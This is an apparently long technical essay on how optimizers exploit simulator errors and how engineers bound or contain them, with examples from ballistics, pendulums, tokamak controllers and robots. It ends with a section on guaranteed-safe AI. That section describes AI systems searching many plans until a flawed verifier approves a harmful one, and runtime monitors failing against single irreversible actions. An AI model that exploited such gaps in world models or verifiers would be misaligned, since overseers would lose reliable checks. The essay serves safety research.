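Wallstrom (2013), in *On the application of McDiarmid's inequality to complex systems*, proved without using any probabilities that the output is never further from its average than the sum of the subdiameters, D₁ + D₂ + … + D_n. Any condition can be reached from any other by changing the inputs one at a time, and each change moves the output by at most that input's subdiameter. The highest and lowest outputs therefore differ by at most this sum, and the average lies between them.

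This strengthens the ballistics result. With two inputs, D₁ + D₂ is at most √2 times the diameter, so the hole's area is never more than 1.41U below its average. Failure would require a drop of 2.93U. So if U is correct, every sphere perforates every plate in the tested range, even at the least favorable thickness and speed. Counting the scatter between identical shots as a third input raises the largest possible drop to only 1.73U.

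The pendulum shows the same thing, and there we can check the answer. Suppose a period of 3.0 seconds or more counts as failure, and that all amplitudes up to 90° and all lengths from 0.9 to 1.1 m are equally likely. The average period is 2.12 seconds, so M/U is 0.88/0.58 = 1.52, and the probability bound allows a 1% chance of failure. The subdiameters of the simulator and its error add up to 0.62 seconds, so the period cannot exceed 2.74 seconds, and its true maximum is 2.48. This second bound is stronger because it rules out failure, and since it doesn't rely on probabilities, it holds even if an optimizer chooses the amplitude and length within those ranges.

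Wallstrom found that this is common when a few inputs account for most of the variation. If the average lies midway between the extremes, McDiarmid's inequality gives the smaller bound at a failure probability of 0.5% only when the effective number of inputs exceeds 10.6. In the computational examples he had considered, that number was often three or four.

The two bounds differ greatly when a system has many inputs. Suppose a system has 100 inputs, each of which can move the output by 1. If the inputs are random, the chance of a deviation larger than about 26 is at most one in a million. An optimizer that sets all 100 may be able to move the output by 100. Engineers who certify such a system for random conditions have therefore shown little about how it behaves when an optimizer chooses the conditions.

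Engineers can tighten the probability bound by dividing the input ranges into parts. Sullivan, Topcu and colleagues (2010), in *Uncertainty quantification via codimension-one partitioning*, showed that a suitable division can make the bound as sharp as desired. But every part has its own modeling-error diameter, so a finer division may require many more experiments.

### Certify, de-certify or cannot decide

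McDiarmid's inequality uses only the average and the subdiameters. Engineers often know more, and *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2013) shows how to get the best bound from whatever they know. In this method, a scenario is a possible response function for the system together with a possible probability distribution for its inputs. The engineers list what they know from physical laws, data and expert judgment, and a computer searches all the scenarios that agree with the list for the lowest and highest probabilities of failure, p_min and p_max. Comparing these with the acceptable probability, ε, gives one of three verdicts.

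| Result of the search | Verdict |
|---|---|
| p_max ≤ ε | Certify: the system is safe even in the worst scenario |
| p_min > ε | De-certify: the system is unsafe even in the best scenario |
| p_min ≤ ε < p_max | Cannot decide: the information is insufficient |

In their example, a steel ball 1.8 mm across hits a steel plate 1.5 to 2.7 mm thick at 2.1 to 2.8 km/s. The plate's angle to the shot varies by up to 30°. Failure again means no perforation. A formula fitted to 56 experimental shots stands in for reality. The inputs are independent, and the average hole area is 5.5 to 7.5 mm². McDiarmid's inequality uses the subdiameters and this average to limit the probability of failure to 66.4%. The best possible bound from the same information is 43.7%, and knowing the whole formula lowers it only to 37.9%.

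The lowest possible probability is zero, because a ball that always hits the thickest plate at top speed always gets through and leaves a hole of about 6.2 mm². The verdict is therefore "cannot decide" for any tolerance below 37.9%. Even a simulator that matched the formula exactly would not change this, because the missing information is how often each condition occurs.

Engineers can use the worst scenario to decide what to measure next. In this example's worst scenario, the ball always arrives head-on at 2.289 km/s, and the plate has its minimum thickness 62% of the time and its maximum thickness otherwise. According to the formula, the thickest plate just stops the ball at that speed. Narrowing the range of angles would not lower the bound, but better information about the plate's thickness should. More generally, Owhadi and colleagues recommend the experiments whose predicted results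 overlap least between safe and unsafe scenarios.

The 37.9% figure has two weaknesses. It comes from a numerical search without a proof of convergence, so a worse scenario may exist. It also depends on the average hole area, which rules out the ball always meeting the thickest plate at low speed. An opponent who could choose the plate thickness and the speed would pick that combination, and every shot would fail.

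### Using old data

Sometimes nobody can run another test because the system no longer exists or testing has become illegal or too expensive. Sullivan, McKerns and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification for Legacy Data Observations of Lipschitz Functions*, adapt the method to data collected earlier for other purposes. They replace the search for the worst condition with an assumed Lipschitz constant for each input.

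Suppose a system has one input between 0 and 1, fails when its output is zero or less, and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If an old test at 0.5 gave an output of 0.6, the output is at least 0.1 everywhere, so the system cannot fail. If the test had been at 0 instead, the same result would allow an output as low as −0.4 at 1. The engineers would then also need some probabilistic information, such as the average output.

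With several inputs, the data and the Lipschitz constants give a highest and a lowest possible output at every condition. A computer can use these bounds to calculate the largest subdiameters that agree with the data. This gives an upper limit on the diameter, while a search by experiment gives a lower limit. The reliability of the upper limit depends on the accuracy of the Lipschitz constants.

In Sullivan and colleagues' main example, 2 of the 32 old tests determined the bound, and removing the other 30 would not have changed it. A large archive may therefore be of little use if its tests are in the wrong places. If one more test is possible, the most informative choice is the one that would change the bound most.

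### Rewarding a policy for finding errors

The ballistics engineers searched over two or three numbers. The states that a robot reaches depend on every earlier action, so the tester has to search for a whole policy. Dann and colleagues treat this search as ordinary training with the simulator's error as the reward. They want the simulator that minimizes the largest gap between real and simulated value over all policies.

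At each step, the error-seeking policy earns a reward equal to the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated distributions of the next state. This is the average distance by which one would have to move the simulated probability to match the real one. Let V*_err be the largest discounted sum of these rewards that any policy can collect in the real system. Their theorem says that

max over π of |V_real(π) − V_sim(π)| ≤ γ L_v V*_err,

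where L_v is a Lipschitz constant for the simulated value as a function of the state.

The proof starts from the identity behind the simulation lemma, in which the gap is γ times the discounted sum of the errors e along the policy's real path. Each e is a difference between two averages of the same value function, so it cannot exceed L_v times the Wasserstein distance. Summing over the steps therefore bounds the gap by γL_v times the policy's discounted error reward, which is at most V*_err for any policy. For example, suppose γ is 0.99, L_v is 10 and no policy can keep the average error above 0.01 per step. Then V*_err is at most 1, and no policy's simulated value is off by more than 9.9.

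The theorem holds in only one direction, although Dann and colleagues describe the two searches as formally equivalent. If no policy can collect much error, every policy's simulated value is accurate. But a policy that collects a lot of error may still have an accurate simulated value, because its errors cancel or don't affect the task. A tester who follows the error reward may therefore use some tests on harmless errors.

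In practice, nobody can calculate the real distribution of the next state, so a neural network called a critic estimates the distance from samples. The algorithm repeatedly trains the critic to tell real transitions from simulated ones, trains the simulator to remove the differences, and uses a policy to collect new data where the critic estimates large errors.

In a small demonstration of the cycle, an agent had to cross a plane divided by a wall with one narrow gap, where a strong wind pushed it down. Random initial data hardly covered the gap, and the first simulator got the wind wrong. The critic identified that region, later rounds sampled it heavily, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

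The next experiment used five simulated machines, from a pendulum to a running robot called HalfCheetah. The initial data contained few examples of sensitive conditions such as ground contact. The new method reduced the error in those conditions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20, compared with a simulator fitted in the standard way. For the pendulum, the error in sensitive conditions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, while the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. These comparisons give the new method an advantage because the standard simulator was fitted only to the biased initial data, so some of the improvement must come from having more data, regardless of where the tests were aimed.

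In a fairer comparison, both methods got a million steps in the real environment. One collected data with the error-seeking policy and the other with a policy that tried to do the task well. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each finished simulator and ran them in the real environment. The new policies came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks when the simulator was built from the error-seeking data, but failed on three of the four when it was built from the other data.

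The likely reason is that a policy that learns in the real environment soon avoids states where it does badly, so its data contain few of them. The ANYmal D recordings, which contained no falls, had a similar problem.

The "real" environment in these experiments was another simulator, MuJoCo, which had an average position error of a quarter of the cube's width in the cube-toss tests. The experiments therefore show that the method can find and correct differences between a learned simulator and MuJoCo. The policy's search for these differences did not put a physical robot at risk of damage.

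### Costs, missed maxima and stronger searches

A million steps is about five and a half hours of operation for a robot that acts 50 times a second. Damage would probably be a greater obstacle than time, because a policy rewarded for simulator errors will drive the robot into hard impacts, falls and extreme speeds, which simulators handle badly. The experiment with the five machines also required starting the real system from any chosen state. This is easy in MuJoCo, but a physical robot can't be started in mid-fall.

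Engineers can do the most dangerous part of the search on a finer model and confirm only the worst few conditions with real tests. This saves hardware, but the search then cannot find errors that both models share. For example, searching with flow models that treated air as an ordinary gas would not have found the Space Shuttle's trim error.

Searching too aggressively can also make a simulator less accurate. On a simulated hopping robot, Dann and colleagues compared two limits on how much extra weight training could give difficult samples. The error in sensitive conditions was 0.077 with a limit of 3 and 0.119 with a limit of 10, and it varied more between runs with the higher limit. Both errors were lower than the standard simulator's 0.140.

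Even with an unlimited budget, a tester would not know when to stop, because search algorithms tend to climb toward a nearby maximum and a larger error may lie in a narrow region that no test has come near. The ballistics conclusion therefore depends on whether the true U is much larger than the reported value. The margin is 2.93 times the reported U and the largest possible drop is 1.41 times the true U, so the conclusion would hold if the true U were twice the reported value, but not if it were three times as large.

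The later optimizer may also search more thoroughly than the tester did. Suppose a tester examines the pendulum at amplitudes up to 179° and finds a largest error of 5.8 seconds. An optimizer whose objective favors wide swings then goes to 179.9°, where the error is 8.8 seconds. The tester needed a real experiment for every condition, while the optimizer can try millions of conditions in the simulator with almost no effort.

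## Can the optimizer be kept to states where the bound holds?

If tests cannot cover every state an optimizer may reach, engineers can try to keep the optimizer to the states the tests do cover. They can restrict its search, subtract an error estimate from the score, train a policy in several simulators at once, or check each new policy against real data before using it.

Most of these measures act on simulated states. The real system's physics differs from the simulator's, so the real system can leave the validation domain while the simulated one stays inside.

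### Checking the model as the search moves

Design engineers often let an optimizer search a coarse model and check its progress with a fine one. In trust-region model management, the optimizer may move only within a set distance, or radius, of the current design. Engineers first correct the coarse model so that its value and slope match the fine model's at the current design. The optimizer then picks the best design within the radius, and the fine model evaluates that design. *Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes the check that follows, which uses the ratio

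ρ = (actual improvement in the fine model) / (improvement predicted by the corrected coarse model).

If ρ is close to 1, the optimizer moves to the new design and the radius can grow. If ρ is small or negative, the optimizer stays where it is and the radius shrinks.

In the pendulum example, where the score rewards wide, quick swings, the small-angle simulator is the coarse model and the exact formula for the period is the fine one. Suppose the search starts at 20° with a radius of 20°. It accepts a move if ρ is at least 0.25, doubles the radius if ρ is above 0.75, and halves it after a rejection.

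| Current amplitude | Radius | Trial amplitude | Predicted gain | Actual gain | ρ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 20° | 40° | 19.5 | 18.9 | 0.97 | accept, double |
| 40° | 40° | 80° | 36.4 | 31.5 | 0.87 | accept, double |
| 80° | 80° | 160° | 51.1 | 9.4 | 0.18 | reject, halve |
| 80° | 40° | 120° | 25.5 | 17.1 | 0.67 | accept |
| 120° | 40° | 160° | 7.2 | −7.7 | −1.07 | reject, halve |
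| 120° | 20° | 140° | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.11 | reject, halve |
| 120° | 10° | 130° | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.58 | accept |

The checked search evaluates the fine model at seven amplitudes and reaches 130°, almost exactly where the true score peaks. Without the checks, it would have gone to the largest amplitude allowed.

According to *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018), matching the coarse model's value and slope to the fine model's ensures that the search converges to an optimum of the fine model. *BISTRO* (2025) notes that a more informative coarse model lets the radius grow, which reduces the number of fine-model evaluations. However, the optimum may be only local, and *Multi-Fidelity Methods for Optimization* (2024) warns that such searches can struggle when the score has many peaks.

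Like any comparison of two models, the check misses errors that both share. The radius limits only the design variables, such as a wing's thickness and twist, so air can separate from a wing whose design is well inside the trust region while both models predict that it stays attached. Engineers could catch this by replacing the fine model with an experiment, but they would then need an experiment for every move, and more to estimate the slopes.

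### A controller kept away from poorly modeled plasmas

A policy that acts thousands of times a second leaves no time to run a finer model, so engineers have to restrict the policy during training. Degrave, Felici and colleagues did this in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022) for a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Their policy set the voltages of all 19 control coils of TCV, a research tokamak, 10,000 times a second. They trained it entirely in a simulator that computes the plasma's shape and current but not how heat moves through it.

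Degrave and colleagues knew of regions where the simulator represented the plasma poorly. They kept the policy out of these with "learned-region avoidance", which lowers the reward for undesirable states and ends the simulated run, with a large penalty, when the policy reaches a forbidden one. They used the same method to avoid a hardware fault in which TCV's power supplies can stick at zero current when a coil's current changes direction. They made currents near zero undesirable, and the policy learned to raise the voltage when a current had to cross zero.

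Like the engineers of the robotic fish, they also varied uncertain parameters during training, a technique known as domain randomization. They varied the plasma's pressure, resistance and current distribution within ranges taken from past experiments, and the policy did not receive the values.

The policy worked on the real machine without further training. In a basic test lasting almost a second, the root-mean-square error was 0.47% for the plasma current and 0.75 cm for the position of the plasma's edge, against targets of 3% and 2 cm. A steady error remained in some quantities.

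This kind of avoidance depends on knowing where the simulator is poor, and it keeps only the simulated plasma out of those regions. The real plasma may still enter them, and a later test on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, illustrates this risk. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained their first controllers without simulating external heating. They imitated its effects by starting each simulated run at a different temperature, after which the plasma cooled.

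In a real test with more heating than in the reference case, the controller kept the center of the plasma on target, but the outer edge moved much closer to the wall. The plasma expanded because its pressure was higher and the controller's coil currents were 15% lower in total. Across the tests with these controllers, the errors in shape and center stayed below 2 cm at low pressure and grew as the pressure rose. The controller had no control over the heating that took the plasma outside the range the controller was trained on.

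To train the next controllers, Subbotin and colleagues scaled the temperature and density profiles by a different factor in each run and held them constant during it. These controllers kept the shape within 1.5 cm and the center within 1 cm, and changes in heating had no visible effect. They were trained on a different reference plasma, so the comparison is not controlled, but the wider range of sustained pressures probably explains much of the improvement. The engineers knew which range to widen because they had seen where the earlier controllers failed.

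Others plan to update the simulator between runs. Antipov (2026), in *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками*, reports that NVIDIA and DeepMind are working on a simulated twin of the SPARC tokamak that will learn from every pulse. Such updates should reduce the error mainly in states the machine has visited.

### Subtracting an error estimate from the score

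Instead of forbidding doubtful states, engineers can make them less attractive. Let S(x) be the true score, Ŝ(x) the simulated score and u(x) an estimate of the simulator's error. The optimizer maximizes

Ŝ(x) − λu(x),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the true error is never larger than λu(x), and call the optimizer's choice x̂. For any other option x,

S(x̂) ≥ Ŝ(x̂) − λu(x̂) ≥ Ŝ(x) − λu(x) ≥ S(x) − 2λu(x).

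The choice is therefore at most 2λu(x) worse than the best option x. If the simulator is accurate near x, the choice is nearly as good as x, however wrong the simulator is elsewhere.

A common way to get u(x) is to run several versions of the simulator and measure how much their outputs differ. An aerodynamic designer, for instance, can evaluate each wing with several turbulence models and penalize wings for which the results differ. Pessimistic model-based learning similarly reduces a policy's reward for visiting states where the predictions of an ensemble of models differ.

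The protection fails if the versions agree and are all wrong. Suppose the pendulum's engineer varies the rod's length between 0.98 and 1.02 m. The simulated score then varies by ±1% at every amplitude, so u(α) = 0.01α. The penalized score, (1 − 0.01λ)α, still rises with amplitude for any λ below 100, so the optimizer still picks 179° if that is the largest amplitude allowed. With λ above 100, it picks an amplitude of zero.

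She does better by comparing two formulas for the period, the small-angle T₀ and the extrapolation T₀(1 + α²/16) that a careful tester might make from small swings. The formulas disagree more as the amplitude grows. With λ = 2 the optimizer picks 111°, where the true score is 85, close to the maximum of 88. With λ = 1 it still picks 179°. To choose between these values of λ, she would need to know something about the true period at large amplitudes.

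Tangri and Calliess faced this tuning problem when comparing their method with SPiDR, which adds a penalty for disagreement to the policy's cost. They used three tasks, each with a second simulator in place of the real system. For a running robot, they started with λ = 7, tried several lower values on three versions of the "real" system, and settled on 0.1. SPiDR then kept its cost within the limit on all three tasks, though it earned less reward than their method. On a physical robot, the same tuning would require running policies not yet known to be safe.

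Training also applies the penalty only along simulated paths. If the real robot drifts into a region that none of the simulated versions reached, training has never penalized the policy for going there.

### Training in several simulators

Varying the parameters of one simulator leaves the form of its equations unchanged. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) went further by training one policy in several physics simulators at the same time. The policy makes a Unitree G1 humanoid robot imitate recorded human motions.

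They support the approach with a theorem. Treat training in N simulators as training in a mixture, which at each step draws the next state from simulator i with probability w_i. For any simulator, the largest gap between real and simulated value over all policies is at most

C · max W₁(real next state, simulated next state),

where the maximum runs over all states and actions, W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, and C depends on the discount factor and on how quickly the value changes with the state. Lei and colleagues conclude that the mixture's gap is no larger than that of the best single simulator. The proof assumes that some mixture is closer to reality, by this measure, than every single simulator is, and it uses the best weights w_i. Nobody can calculate those weights without knowing the real dynamics.

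The assumption is stronger than it looks, because a mixture picks one simulator's prediction at random instead of averaging them. Suppose a dropped cube bounces 4 cm in reality, 3 cm in one simulator and 5 cm in another. Each simulator is off by 1 cm, and so is every mixture of the two. If the real outcome is certain, mixing can reduce the largest error only when the simulators make their worst errors in different states. For example, if one is off by 1 cm only when the cube lands on an edge and the other only when it lands on a corner, an equal mixture is off by 0.5 cm on average in both cases.

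The proof also treats each single simulator's upper limit as if some policy always reached it, which is false in general.

In the main experiment, Lei and colleagues trained policies on 14 motions and tested them in MuJoCo, which they had not used for training. A run failed if the average error in the position of the robot's body parts exceeded half a meter at any time.

| Simulators used for training | Success in MuJoCo |
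|---|---|
| IsaacSim | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 12.1% |
| IsaacGym | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 10.0% |
| IsaacSim, Genesis and IsaacGym | 56.4% |

The headline improvement of 52.8 percentage points is over IsaacSim alone. The improvement over IsaacGym alone is 6.4 points, and training in IsaacSim and Genesis together was slightly worse than training in Genesis alone. Most of the success in MuJoCo therefore seems to depend on including IsaacGym. With IsaacGym as the unseen simulator, however, a policy trained in both Genesis and IsaacSim succeeded in 40.0% of runs, compared with 4.3% for Genesis alone and 14.3% for IsaacSim alone.

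Lei and colleagues also report that their policies worked on the real robot without further training, but they give no measurements of their performance. Those policies used parameter randomization as well, so the test does not isolate the effect of using several simulators.

Engineers can also train in one model and keep others for testing. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, trained a policy to control the energy and magnetic configuration of a simulated plasma the size of the one planned for ITER, a large international tokamak. Its overall error was 3.2% in the training model and 5.3% and 4.3% in two others, which had different heat transport, density and heating. This is good evidence that the policy does not depend on the details of one transport model. But all three models left out the delays of physical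 control hardware, so the tests could not reveal problems caused by those delays. The real plasma could leave the range that the models cover because of the delays, or because of anything else that all three get wrong.

### Testing a new policy on the old one's records

Engineers can also use real data to correct a policy while it runs. A simple method is integral correction, which adds up the error over time and adjusts the command until the error disappears. It addresses steady errors such as those in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), where a learned controller followed its targets on a real tokamak but did not settle exactly on them. Xing, Ma and colleagues found in simulation that an integral term made their controller more robust to a mismatch between model and machine (*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U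 spherical tokamak*, 2026). On the real machine, their learned controller kept the plasma stable in more than ten discharges, with an average error typically between 1 and 5 mm.

Such corrections begin only after the policy is in control. Dejavu, a test by Tangri and Calliess, uses the records of a safe policy that is already running to decide whether a new one may take control. It estimates the new policy's cost by reweighting those records, without using the simulator. Suppose the old policy turns left half the time in some state and the new one would do so 60% of the time. A recorded left turn then gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and a right turn a weight of 0.8. Multiplying each cost in a run by the product of the weights so far gives a reweighted cost whose average equals the new policy's expected cost on the real system.

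To decide when the records are sufficient, scale the reweighted cost Y and the permitted cost m to lie between 0 and 1. Start with K = 1 and, after each run, multiply K by

1 + b(m − Y),

where the stake b may depend only on earlier runs. If the new policy's true average cost is m or more, K cannot grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The engineers can therefore check K as often as they like and deploy the new policy as soon as it reaches 1/α.

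Repeating this test forever with the same α would eventually let an unsafe policy through. In the simplest version of their schedule, Tangri and Calliess divide a fixed total error probability among successive tests, in fractions of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. Dejavu also lets a successful test pass its share on to later ones. In the experiments, the total was 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the chance that the first policy was unsafe. So with at least 90% probability, every policy ever deployed has an expected cost within the limit, although single runs can still exceed it.

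The guarantee requires bounded costs, independent runs and a real system that does not change. The records used to test the new policy must not have been used to train or select it. The product of the weights must never exceed a known cap, which was 2.72 in the experiments. In the example above, six left turns in a row bring the product to 2.99, which is above that cap. A policy that behaves very differently from the old one soon exceeds the cap, so the policy has to be improved in small steps.

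The amount of data a test needs depends on the slack s, the distance between the new policy's expected cost and the limit. When random variation in the reweighted cost dominates, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/s², so half the slack requires four times the data. An optimistic simulator produces policies with less slack than it predicts. Engineers can compensate by training to a limit that is stricter than the real one by at least the gap given by the simulation lemma. Tangri and Calliess used no such margin in their experiments and relied on the test to reject unsafe policies.

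Dejavu stayed within its 10% allowance on all three tasks, over 20 training runs each, and earned more reward than the other safe methods. A method that trained directly on the "real" system earned the most but often exceeded the safety limit. For the running robot, Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million real steps, which would take 53 hours at 50 steps a second.

The condition on the weights did not hold in these experiments. Tangri and Calliess cut off any product above the cap and measured how much of the total weight remained. The share should have been 100% but averaged 80% for the running robot, 92% for a navigation task and 98% for a grid world. Cutting off weight underestimates a new policy's cost. If a fifth of the weight were missing at every step, the estimate for the running robot could be too low by as much as 20, while the limit was 5. The possible error is smaller because the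 early steps count most and usually lose less weight. Still, the theorem does not cover the good results for this robot, which are evidence only of how Dejavu performs in practice.

Because the records come from the real system, they include any departures from the simulator's validation domain. The method is weakest when the new policy often reaches a state that the old policy almost never reaches, because the few recorded runs that lead there have the largest weights, and the cap reduces those weights.

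### A margin between the simulated and the real state

Restricting the simulated state to the validation domain can still leave the real state outside it, because the two states differ. This is more likely when performance improves toward the edge of the domain, because the optimizer then moves the simulated state to the edge, where a small error can put the real state outside.

Suppose engineers have tested a robot at speeds up to 2 m/s. They have grounds for a uniform bound, so that from any state in this range the simulator's error in the next speed is at most ε = 0.01 m/s. Let e_t be the difference between the real and simulated speeds after t steps, starting from zero. Let L be the largest factor by which a difference between two speeds can grow in one simulated step, with the policy in control. Then

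e_{t+1} ≤ L·e_t + ε, and so e_t ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1)).

The engineers can find L from the simulator. A margin of e_t between the simulated speed and the 2 m/s limit keeps the real speed inside the domain. As long as the real speed is inside, the bound ε covers the next step, and the margin keeps the real speed inside after that step. For a 50-step maneuver, the margin is as follows.

| Growth factor L | Margin needed | Highest permitted simulated speed |
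|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 m/s | 1.90 m/s |
| 1.0 | 0.50 m/s | 1.50 m/s |
| 1.05 | 2.09 m/s | none |

If feedback shrinks differences by 10% per step, the margin stays small however long the maneuver lasts. If differences grow by 5% per step, the margin exceeds the whole tested range, so the bound cannot be applied to any maneuver of this length. In a collision, a tiny difference in speed can decide whether the robot stays upright, so L can be too large for any margin to be useful.

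### Monitors and fallback controllers

The margin fails if ε was wrong, so engineers can add a monitor on the real system. When the measured state approaches the edge of the validation domain, the monitor switches control to a simple fallback that does not rely on the simulator. Subbotin and colleagues propose this for fusion power plants, which operate in only a few regimes. The range of plasmas used in training would define normal operation, and anything outside it would trigger the machine's protection systems.

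The monitor has to trigger before the robot reaches the edge of the tested range, 2 m/s. Suppose the speed sensor is accurate to 0.05 m/s, and up to three steps can pass between the last reading below the threshold and the fallback taking control. If the motors can add at most 0.04 m/s per step, the speed can exceed the threshold by 0.05 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.17 m/s, so the monitor must trigger at a reading of 1.83 m/s. The sensor can also read 0.05 m/s too high, so the real speed has to stay below 1.78 m/s to avoid false alarms. With the margin of 0.10 m/s for L = 0.9, the simulated speed has to stay below 1.68 m/s. Together, the monitor and the margin exclude 16% of the tested range. The 0.04 m/s limit comes from the power of the motors, so the 0.17 m/s bound holds even where the simulator is wrong.

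A fallback must also be able to recover the system from wherever it takes over. A two-legged robot in mid-stride cannot simply stop, as a wheeled robot usually can. Many tokamak plasmas need constant active control, because without it any vertical displacement grows exponentially. Xing and colleagues report that 95 of 251 recent discharges on the EXL-50U tokamak ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and that uncontrolled vertical movement caused 77% of the disruptions. The fallback on such a machine has to be another active controller or a fast, planned shutdown.

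Finally, a monitor can detect only departures that its sensors register. Choi and colleagues tested their simulated controller with a faulty measurement of the plasma's energy. The controller brought the reading back to within about 3 MJ of the 270 MJ target each time, but the actual energy was about 223 MJ when the sensor read 50 MJ too high and about 318 MJ when it read 50 MJ too low. A monitor using the same sensor would have reported normal operation in both cases, so it would need a separate measurement of the energy to detect the fault.

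## Can the error be bounded well enough to prove an AI system safe?

Most ways of keeping an optimizer from exploiting a simulator's errors reduce the risk without ruling it out. Some AI researchers want to go further and prove the safety of AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, because testers can miss a dangerous behavior and a capable system may behave differently once people start using it. Since harm happens in the world, such a proof needs a mathematical model of the world, and any error in that model can make the proof wrong about reality.

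### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of proposals for proving AI systems safe. A world model predicts the effects of the AI system's actions. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier tries to prove that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit. The system may act only if the proof succeeds.

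The world model is a simulator with a very wide scope, and Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim that it can be exact. They require it to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, "if feasible", to over-approximate those effects conservatively. A conservative model allows everything that could happen, even if it also allows things that could not.

They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data ranks low, a model that human experts have fully audited ranks higher, and a model proved to be a "sound abstraction" of the laws of physics ranks higher still. An abstraction is sound if it allows every change that the detailed laws allow. Villarino's limits on the pendulum's period have this property because the true period lies between them at every amplitude up to 90°.

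Proving soundness means bounding the difference between a coarse model and a fine one, namely fundamental physics. The fine model's own error would hardly matter, because physicists have tested those laws so thoroughly. But Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computation to be immense, and they acknowledge that even perfect laws would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on what human cells contain, which nobody can deduce from the laws alone.

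### A set of distributions in place of one

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing what people might do without saying how likely each possibility is. In their formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Such a model might put the chance that a pedestrian steps into the road in the next second anywhere from 0 to 5%.

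The verifier has to check the specification for every distribution in the set. The guarantee then holds in reality if the true distribution is in the set at every step, even if nobody knows which one it is. The engineers therefore need grounds for believing that the set is wide enough, rather than an accurate prediction. No finite number of tests can establish that the set is wide enough for every state.

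The definition leaves room for doubt about the model itself. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule: if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This requires a very small ε. A controller that acts 50 times a second takes 180,000 steps in an hour. To be 99% sure of a safe hour, its engineers need ε to be below about 6 in 100 million. That bound must also hold in the states that this system brings about, so tests of a different policy may provide little evidence for it.

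One suggestion is to approve the system for a limited time and shut it down unless the verifier approves it again. This makes each proof easier, but the risks from successive periods still add up.

### Missing equations and missing data

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology do not provide complete sets of rules from which to prove what will happen. He uses the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing as an example of what proofs can do today. Engineers used formal verification to check that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By his figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

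Dickson mainly objects to a more ambitious proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues for an AI system that could verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative limit. He argues that precisely predicting what a new virus would do would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated a very simple cell of 2 billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

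The simulation would also need data about the body's starting state. Dickson points to a project at Google that took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. For social harms, it isn't even clear what to measure. Designers trying to prove that a chatbot never misinforms anyone could not know in advance whose minds to model.

A commenter on Dickson's post correctly pointed out that the proposals also include much narrower checks, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a check doesn't require a simulated body. But the paper also includes the broad version, and Dickson's objection to it holds unless someone finds a conservative shortcut that avoids simulating the body in detail.

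Hatfield-Dodds makes a more general objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He develops a widely used software-testing tool and supports formal verification for some purposes. But he thinks a proof relative to a world model hasn't solved the safety problem and has "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather ask directly which threats are serious and why.

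Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. Writing these beliefs down in a world model at least lets regulators and critics examine them. That is an advantage, but explicit beliefs can still be too inaccurate to support a proof.

They also argue that accurate world models must be possible if AI is dangerous, since a system would need accurate predictions to carry out a complicated plan against humanity. This argument is weaker, because such a system needs to predict well only along the path it takes and can correct mistakes on the way, while a proof of safety has to cover every path the system might take.

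### An optimizer that searches for approved plans

The AI system itself makes the problem harder. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure of harm that works in normal situations can fail once a system optimizes against it, and a world model can fail in the same way. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) says that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action "appear acceptable".

A large search makes rare errors matter, as with the rare overrated designs in the earlier example. If one plan in a million is harmful but the verifier approves it anyway, an AI system that searches a billion plans will find about a thousand such plans. If these plans score higher because they cut corners in ways the model does not represent, the system will choose one even if it does not intend harm.

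Human attackers already exploit such omissions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have hacked some formally verified computer systems through physical properties of their hardware. The attackers did not need to find a mistake in the proofs.

Runtime monitors can catch some errors that the proof missed, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using them with a trusted backup system. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes estimating the world model's error from observations during use and correcting the safety estimate accordingly. Both measures help when an error becomes visible before it does harm, but they would be of little use against a single irreversible action, such as releasing a virus.

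Another reply is to claim less than absolute safety. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple accepts that nobody will have enough information to prove that an unlucky coincidence won't cause a catastrophe, so he aims for guaranteed limits on the probability of catastrophe. Those limits are easier to meet, but they hold in reality only if the world model's set of probabilities includes the true ones.

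### How wide the model can become

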